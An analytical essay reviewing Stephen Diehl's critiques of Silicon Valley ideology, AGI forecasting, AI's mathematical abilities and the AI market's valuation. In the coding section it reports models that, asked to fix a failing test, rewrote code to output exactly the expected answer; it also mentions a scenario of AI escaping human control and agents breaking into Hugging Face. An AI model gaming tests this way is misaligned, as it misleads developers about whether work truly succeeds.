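Diehl next argues that people use the expected Singularity to justify deregulation, though he quotes nobody who reasons this way. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in the investor Marc Andreessen, who claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die for want of AI is "a form of murder". *Deep Hype* calls this a longtermist obligation, but the deaths Andreessen lists, from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, are not in the far future. His argument depends only on a confident forecast that AI will prevent them, and it leaves out any deaths that AI might cause. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that treating AGI as inevitable also gives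 governments an excuse to do nothing, because if one company does not build it, another will.

Diehl says the same expectation excuses the use of energy, water and minerals. If humanity is only a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, as Musk allegedly put it, then damaging the planet may seem acceptable. Diehl adds, without quoting Schmidt, that Schmidt has acknowledged AI's enormous energy needs. The phrase "planet-incinerating" is Diehl's own. A company may also build a gas-fired data centre simply because customers will pay for its output.

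"Exit" is the plan to leave existing states for charter cities, floating settlements or "network states" with private rules. Diehl sees these as lifeboats for an elite that no longer wants to share decisions with everyone else. The threat to leave could also give rich people leverage over the governments they stay under. The link to AGI is weak, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts a machine that kills "literally everyone on Earth", and a bunker in New Zealand would not protect anyone from that, so people who plan to sit out the collapse must be afraid of something else.

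### LessWrong and the diagnosis

Diehl is more careful about the rationalists than his title suggests. He says the technofascist mindset "often finds fertile ground" on LessWrong, Hacker News and Slate Star Codex. He calls these communities "not inherently fascist", but says their focus on optimisation "can sometimes" lead members to discount experience they cannot measure and to accept elitist or utilitarian arguments for re-engineering society. This has probably happened in some cases, but Diehl gives no example and does not say how common it is.

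Brennan, who defends these communities, comes close to granting part of this. Torres had objected to their grisly thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that it is better to torture one person than to let a vast number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Brennan answers that moral philosophers often discuss such cases and mostly ignore their conclusions after class. Rationalists and effective altruists, Brennan says, are unusual because they act on some of the conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger". They talk about "getting off the crazy train", or refusing to follow an argument past a certain point, but Brennan admits that they struggle to say on what principle they stop.

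Another difficulty is that "decels", one of the words Diehl says technofascists use to dehumanise others, is an insult aimed at LessWrong's side of the argument. As Torres explains, accelerationists use it for people who want AI to slow down, and the most prominent of these people is Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community.

Diehl warns early on against straw men and says the group is not monolithic, but he ends by calling its members "deeply disturbed men" whose behaviour is often indistinguishable from sociopathy. He has no personality measurements and no comparison group. A taste for abstraction and for winning arguments is also common among academics and lawyers, so it cannot by itself explain hostility to democracy.

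A critic could instead analyse what AI executives have written, as Pérez-Urbina (2025) does in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. He coded individual sentences in 14 texts that leading executives published between 2017 and 2025, marking those for and against the idea that technology is the best answer to social problems. One score subtracts the sentences against from those in favour, adjusted for how the writer handles worries about AI, and another measures how evenly the text is divided. He found that enthusiasm generally rose after the launch of ChatGPT, and that executives often raised a risk only to propose more technology as the cure. Both findings fit Diehl's critique. But the executives also held a broad range of positions and had become more polarised, which we would not expect if they shared a single "technofascist mind". The sample is small, and the scores describe what people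 published, which may not be what they believe.

### Believers or performers

Eight months earlier, Diehl had opened his essay comparing AI leaders to wrestlers by saying that those leaders were not sincere. He now writes that dismissing technofascists as "merely greedy or nihilistic is inaccurate and strategically foolish", because they are often intensely driven by values. In 2023, he had himself called effective accelerationism nihilistic. He does not explain either change.

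The 2024 essay's spectrum of belief suggests that both essays could be right if the leaders are cynics and their engineers and admirers are believers. But the later essay is about Silicon Valley's "power brokers", including founders and venture capitalists, so many of the same people would have to be both cynics and believers.

It is better to separate beliefs about society from beliefs about AGI. A founder can sincerely think that clever people should rule, and also announce that AGI is eighteen months away to bring in money. Diehl describes a similar mixture in his ninth trait, where unbelievers promote Christianity because it keeps the masses in order. But he says that the expectation of a Singularity drives concrete actions and directs large flows of capital, which sounds like real belief. So the two essays disagree about whether leaders believe their own forecasts, and the surveys and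 resignations of 2026 mostly support the later essay.

In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White calls effective altruism and effective accelerationism a thin philosophical veneer over greed, a view that Diehl came to reject. White asks where to find the billionaires who adopted such a philosophy and then decided that their fortunes were indefensible. This is a fair test, because a belief that requires no sacrifice deserves suspicion. White concedes that some effective altruists do give away much of what they earn and live modestly. Ethan Zuckerman is also a critic, but writes in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* that doomers and accelerationists both "sincerely believe" in what they propose. The difference matters to Diehl's strategists because they can embarrass a hypocrite by publishing his private views, but this won't work on a believer who has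 already made those views public.

### TESCREAL and the problem of grouping

Diehl's argument resembles an older one that he does not mention. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism (the first organised transhumanist movement), singularitarianism, cosmism (which adds the spread of new kinds of mind through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their 2024 paper, they examine which ideologies drive the race to build AGI (Jaiswal 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). They drew on leading figures' writings, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. They argue that the seven movements overlap in membership, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, share its discriminatory attitudes, and promise either utopia or apocalypse. On a page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's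 institute DAIR, they add that AGI's builders use the language of safety to evade accountability.

This case is better supported than Diehl's psychological claims because a reader can check documents and donations. The charge of descent from eugenics is its weaker part. Van Geuns points out that eugenics was ordinary science in its day and that statistics developed alongside it, so the association is too widespread to discredit anyone in particular. The definitions are also loose. In the 2023 article, Torres first says that a TESCREAList endorses most or all of the bundle, and later that the word covers anyone "linked to more than one" of the movements. Many people could meet the second definition without meeting the first.

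Torres also groups people who want AI stopped with people who want it accelerated, and calls their quarrel a "family dispute". On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, Torres puts effective altruism and accelerationism an inch apart, and the study of AI's present harms about three feet away. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions, among them that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, and a medieval peasant would see both as believers in elections and equal laws. Knowing the assumptions behind a dispute is different from knowing what each side believes, and Brennan says Torres is rarely careful about the distinction. Brennan's essay is weaker on Torres's hostility to economic growth, because Torres could be entirely wrong about growth without being wrong about Silicon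 Valley. Brennan does not answer the charge about eugenics.

Torres can defend the grouping because Torres is describing a shared vision of the future. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research, but as Arc reports, citing Torres, they still think a safe superintelligence would be desirable one day. The grouping is much harder for Diehl to defend, because he is describing the beliefs' political effects. He says that millenarian belief serves to justify dismantling regulation. By Torres's own account, longtermists want governments to regulate AGI projects, while most accelerationists want governments to keep out. Both expect an enormous transformation soon, but they draw opposite conclusions about the law because they disagree about the danger. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, published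 the same month as Diehl's essay, accuses only the accelerationists of authoritarianism, and the charge fits them better.

As Richard Seymour argued, fear of AGI can still speed up its development. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres, likewise argues that the threat of apocalypse drives believers to develop AGI first. The investor Jaan Tallinn put early money into DeepMind and co-founded both Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. His record is a reason to be wary of anyone who funds AGI development while warning about it.

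### What a likeness to religion proves

Torres calls the bundle a secular religion, with AGI as its God and a "heaven" that people build for themselves. Diehl says much the same about the Singularity. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot concludes that because today's prophecy resembles the old ones, the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties.

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan accepts the resemblance to religion but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. He is not a neutral party, since he is a visiting researcher at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. He discusses the theology in more detail than Diehl does. Accelerationists remind him of the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who thought that a godlike being stands above morality and that they could become godlike by throwing off restraint. People who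 worry about AI safety remind him of late medieval theologians who were troubled by the idea of a God who could do anything. Those theologians distinguished what God does within a moral order from what God could do without one, much as researchers now distinguish aligned from unaligned AI.

Moynihan then turns to a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was only Christian end-times belief in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea that grew out of people's own discoveries during the centuries when the apocalypse failed to arrive. People then used it to answer questions that Christianity had taught them to ask, such as what history is for, and in doing so they claimed too much for it. If Blumenberg is right, an idea's origin does not discredit it but does show where people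 are likely to overstretch it.

Human extinction also differs in content from a religious apocalypse, in which justice finally triumphs, because the universe would carry on with nobody left to care about justice. The forecast most like the Christian one is the hopeful one, in which an aligned AGI settles every question and history reaches a perfect end. Moynihan thinks believers should distrust themselves here, because people who think perfection is within reach may want to lock it in without debate. Diehl's worry about elites who claim to know humanity's destiny is well founded on this point, and it applies to some people who work on safety as well as to accelerationists.

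AGI talk's resemblance to religion can still count as weak evidence against it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* lists the millennialist sound of AGI talk as one reason for scepticism, along with earlier failed predictions. Past believers in an apocalypse were often certain, and they were all wrong, so certainty alone is not a good reason to believe a prediction. But nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the failure of every past prediction is less reassuring than it seems.

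Van Geuns makes better use of the comparison with religion. She criticises Torres for using "secular religion" to expose believers as dupes, and calls the phrase "not a gotcha but a guidepost". When people announce a new age, she looks for what is passing from old owners to new ones. Altman thanks our parents and grandparents for the "scaffolding" they built. In practice, companies train their models on writing and images that belonged to everyone, then sell access by subscription. This supports Diehl's claim that belief in AGI helps concentrate power, without judging whether the believers are sane.

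None of this shows whether the forecast is correct. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) directly challenges the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. If that argument fails, longtermism loses some of its appeal, because many longtermists regard AI as this century's leading existential risk. Diehl argues in the opposite direction, using the believers' faults as a reason to doubt their beliefs.

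## What AI can do and what it is worth: Diehl's claims and the record to December 2026

Diehl also has technical reasons for doubting that AGI is near, and he knows the technology better than most critics of the industry. An August 2026 copy of his list of posts on AI has 38 entries. Judging by their titles, about 30 are technical, on subjects such as fine-tuning a language model or writing GPT-2 as a single function. He posted two of these in the fortnight before the essay that compared AI leaders to wrestlers. The newest entry dates from February 2026, so the list doesn't cover the events of autumn 2026, and Diehl may have changed his mind since.

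### Word calculators

In *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*, from February 2024, Diehl compares a language model to a calculator, which does arithmetic without understanding number theory. Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Diehl says a model cannot know anything because it has no machinery for belief and no internal picture of the world to check a sentence against. He allows that some future design might be able to know things, but calls it "willful self-deception" to say that current models are "almost there".

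Diehl makes one claim about what the models are and another about what they will be able to do, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Chess programs have no beliefs in his sense either, and they beat every human player. Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, if one requires understanding and the other defines AGI, as OpenAI's charter does, by whether the system can do the work, which is mostly what investors and employees care about.

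Diehl's next piece on the subject, *AI Slopocalypse 2027*, from May 2025, parodies *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April in which AI systems automate AI research and escape human control. In Diehl's version, a company called OpenSlop automates the production of junk videos, and by the early 2030s humanity lies in pods watching them. His mock forecasters admit to relying on "the ideological superstructure that, coincidentally, pays our bills". The piece suggests that Diehl found mass distraction a more believable danger than a machine takeover, though a parody should not be counted as a prediction.

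By August 2025, when he wrote *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem*, Diehl was making claims that events could test. He writes as a daily user of coding models. He found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could find one typo in a codebase of hundreds of thousands of lines, then get stuck in a loop over a simple text edit. He found Anthropic's Claude models dependable and OpenAI's GPT-5 "next to useless" for anything beyond short scripts. When he asked a model to fix a failing test, it would often rewrite the code to output exactly the answer the test expected. Diehl treats this as an exasperating quirk, but it is also a small example of a system meeting the measured goal and missing the intended one, which worries safety researchers.

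Diehl concluded that the models were "late on the S-curve of improvement through sheer scale", meaning that the fast gains were over. He said they would not write secure modules for the core of the Linux operating system "anytime soon", and that they resembled a Honda Civic more than a nuclear weapon. The Honda Civic comparison has aged badly, because eleven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Diehl was probably right that such models would become cheap commodities, but models that can break into computers are more worrying when everybody has them.

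### The Lean test

In February 2026, six months after the coding essay, Diehl asked Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 to help him build a small library of textbook category theory in Lean, without borrowing from existing libraries. He describes this small experiment in *Can Opus 4.6 do Category Theory in Lean?* Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and category theory studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Diehl had been rebuilding the same library in one language after another for about ten years. The task is a good test because Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to judge whether a plausible argument is sound.

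Diehl gave Claude two free add-ons. One, by Oliver Dressler, let it read Lean's error messages and see what remained to be proved at any line. The other, by Cameron Freer, added higher-level proof commands. Claude could therefore write a step, see why Lean rejected it and try again. Diehl and Claude produced about 900 lines in two 30-minute sessions.

Claude wrote the basic definitions without difficulty. It also proved the Yoneda lemma, a central result which implies that the maps into an object determine that object. The hardest theorem was that a monad, which programmers use to chain computations, is a monoid (roughly, something with a well-behaved multiplication) in a certain category. The monad laws hold at one object at a time, and the proof has to turn them into equations between whole transformations. Claude's proof had the right structure but took 22 dense lines, which came down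 to 7 after Diehl showed it which parts to separate and name. Claude also needed help with rewrites that required planning several steps ahead. Diehl answered the question in his title with "yes, kinda mostly".

This is one expert's experience with one project. The theorems are standard, so Claude's training data may have included similar proofs, and Lean can check that a proof is correct but not whether the model recalled it. Rongge (2026), in *LeanCat benchmark (category theory in Lean 4)*, reported far worse results a month earlier. On 100 category theory problems, the best model solved 8.25% on the first attempt and 12% within four attempts. The two results don't conflict, because the models tested predate Opus 4.6 and 80 of the problems were of medium or high difficulty. But they suggest that Diehl's guidance and the add-ons made a large difference.

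Diehl had run the same exercise on earlier models, and the trend he reports is more informative than the verdict. A year earlier, models could barely write valid Lean, and six months earlier they managed simple proofs. He wrote that "it's gotten exponentially better in the last six months". Those six months began in August 2025, when he had placed the models late on the S-curve. In July 2025 he had listed an "inability to reason abstractly" among their faults, but in February 2026 he put "reasoning" in quotation marks and left it to philosophers to decide whether the models reason.

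So Diehl's view of what AI can do changed, at least for formal mathematics, though he does not say so. He could answer that he had nothing to retract, because his August claim concerned scale alone and he credits much of the later gain to the add-ons. In informal trials, letting Claude deliberate for longer did not obviously improve its proofs. But customers pay for what the model and its tools can do together, which Diehl had also doubted in August.

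### Seventeen months from "not even close"

In *The Future of Maths May Be Deeply Weird*, from 11 June 2025, Diehl imagines a "far future" in which a data centre works on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. After some weeks it returns a proof that a computer can check but no human could follow. Mathematicians would know that the hypothesis was true without knowing why. "We're not there yet", he adds. "Not even close." He had watched the mathematician Terence Tao try out models that made elementary errors in logic.

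On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. A person writing 100 lines of Lean a day would need more than 460 years to write that much. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, and that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages before Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

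The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers established this within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several separate proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

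Diehl predicted the nature of the event almost exactly but was far off on the date, though he had also written that it took no great leap of imagination to see how fast things might change. Whether any human will ever understand the proof remains open, since the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to explain its new ideas.

Most other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and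 Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue (a recent period's sales projected over twelve months) of $90 billion by the end of the year. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the finding favors his position, although his own forecasts were among those that proved too low. He finds that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well. This is awkward for Diehl, who had mocked founders for perpetually promising AGI in 18 months. For this period, the leaders' near-term claims were better guides than most independent forecasts, but they concerned intermediate steps, and nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI itself.

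Diehl seems to have erred by looking at only one source of progress. He argued that training larger models on more data was bringing smaller and smaller gains. Todd lists four drivers: this initial training; reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers; extra computing time for each question; and the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. Todd says all four have kept working. Diehl knew about the others, and his June essay on mathematics describes a network that learns by reinforcement, with a proof checker's verdict as its reward. Six days later, in an essay on the AI market, he wrote that no breakthrough was on the horizon that would make models reliable enough for most office work.

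He has one good defence, an exception he makes in the same market essay for tasks with binary answers, where anyone can tell which model is better. FrontierMath, Lean and the Riemann hypothesis all fit that exception, because a computer can check the answer and a developer can use the check for training. No computer can check a legal strategy or a hospital's staffing plan in this way. The models may therefore still be "limited" at much of the work that companies hoped to automate, even though they no longer are in mathematics.

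### What the industry is worth

That market essay, *What is AI actually worth?*, was titled *What is AI market actually worth?* when Diehl listed it in June 2025. He calls AI a real and lasting industry whose "true market capitalization is measured in the tens of billions, not trillions". He gives no arithmetic for the figure and does not say which companies it covers.

Diehl offers a set of assumptions. Models are too unreliable for most office work and will stay that way. Executives buy them anyway because they dream of a company without employees, and consultants encourage the dream. Most of the resulting projects fail, and he puts the failure rate at 95%, citing unnamed studies. Image and video generators make little money for anyone except Nvidia, which sells the chips. Even coding assistants, the best application, lose money. Venture funds keep investing because they have cash that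 they must put somewhere, and their early stakes look like successes when SoftBank or a Gulf state's fund buys in at a higher price. Diehl had used this greater-fool argument against crypto, and here he applies it to company shares.

He also blames Bay Area rationalists, whom he accuses of practising "nerd Scientology". He quotes, without naming its author, a passage about a future AI that punishes people who gave too little money to prevent catastrophe, and presents it as the "intellectual backbone" of their movement. The passage comes from the 2010 LessWrong post behind the Roko's basilisk thought experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post, so it is a poor sample of what the site's readers believe.

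Revenue gives a rough check on Diehl's $50 billion estimate. If investors pay 20 times a company's yearly profit, an industry worth $50 billion would earn $2.5 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, so they would need a profit margin of only 2.5% to be worth that much. Diehl's figure therefore looks much too low, unless these companies can never keep more than a tiny share of their revenue as profit.

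A company that sells computing below cost will find plenty of customers, and Diehl warned in August 2025 that investors were subsidising the price of coding tools to get programmers hooked. He also expected a model as good as the best then available to run on a laptop within a few years. If rivals sell nearly the same thing for almost nothing, a company can increase its sales without ever making a profit.

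The same calculation also counts against the optimists. A valuation of $2 trillion, at 20 times profit, requires $100 billion in yearly profit, which was the two companies' entire yearly revenue. If they kept a quarter of their revenue as profit, they would need to sell four times as much. Investors may be right to expect this, given how fast sales have grown, but they are paying for growth that has not happened yet. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*, reported Goldman's view that $19 trillion of market value was running ahead of AI's economic impact so far. Although share prices normally run ahead of present results, the size of the gap gives some support to Diehl's complaint about trillions, but none to his figure of tens of billions.

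Evidence about customers also supports Diehl. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". If buyers don't benefit, they will eventually stop buying. But 37% is well above the 5% of projects that Diehl thinks succeed, though the two numbers measure different things. Flat profits also have at least two possible explanations. The models may be unable to do the work, as Diehl believes, or they may be able to do it but companies have not yet reorganised around them. The survey doesn't show which is right. The first explanation has become harder to believe for programming, but remains quite plausible for jobs whose results are hard to check.

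### The case for a crash

A month after his estimate, Diehl explained in *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst* why he would welcome a collapse. He argued first that the spending was wasteful. A few technology companies were going to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, about the size of Portugal's economy, and he mentioned reports that Amazon was getting back perhaps twenty cents on the dollar. He thought the money and the engineers could have gone to cybersecurity, medical diagnostics or logistics, and that little would be lost in a collapse because progress was stalling anyway.

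He then turns to the dot-com crash of 2000, which killed companies that had no business model but left behind very cheap fibre-optic lines and data centres that later internet companies used to grow. Diehl expects an AI crash to help small teams in the same way, and expects those teams to solve particular problems for paying customers instead of trying to build a god. He thinks the open-source models, the research papers and the technology itself would survive. He calls the technology "genuinely limitedly useful", which sums up his position that summer fairly well.

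The spending was larger than Diehl said. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 total for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $410 billion. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that the boom had pushed Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more, including on investments, than their businesses brought in. This supports Diehl's claim that the companies cannot keep spending at this rate without outside money or much higher sales. It doesn't show that the investments are bad, because a firm can also run short of cash while building a factory that later makes a profit.

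His argument from stalled progress has fared worst. If the large laboratories had collapsed in the summer of 2025, the later advances would probably have come more slowly. That would be a drawback of a crash, except to people who want AI development stopped, who would see it as a benefit. Diehl does not consider their view. The comparison with fibre is also imperfect, because optical cable can stay useful for decades, whereas AI chips go out of date within a few years. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips.

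Diehl expects the losses to fall on speculators. In the June essay he had been less sure, and hoped that the crash would not drag down the wider stock market, where many people keep their retirement savings. Baker, in *Why the Bursting of the AI Bubble Would Be Good for the Economy*, agrees with him about the outcome, but recalls that the end of the dot-com bubble brought the recession of 2001. Furman estimates that data-centre construction has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports, and that the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Losing that would hurt the economy, though a financial panic could do much more damage.

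Seventeen months later, the crash has not come. Diehl never gave a date, so he has not been proved wrong, but he criticizes people who predict the Singularity for protecting themselves in the same way. He could have made his prediction testable by naming a price or a year.

The advances of 2026 also don't show that Diehl was wrong about the uses of AGI talk, because a claim can attract money whether or not the technology delivers. A crash in AI investment would be a better test of that part of his argument. If investment collapsed while the models kept improving, and executives stopped talking about AGI, he could fairly say that the money had been sustaining the talk. He would need another explanation if they kept making the same claims after the money was gone.
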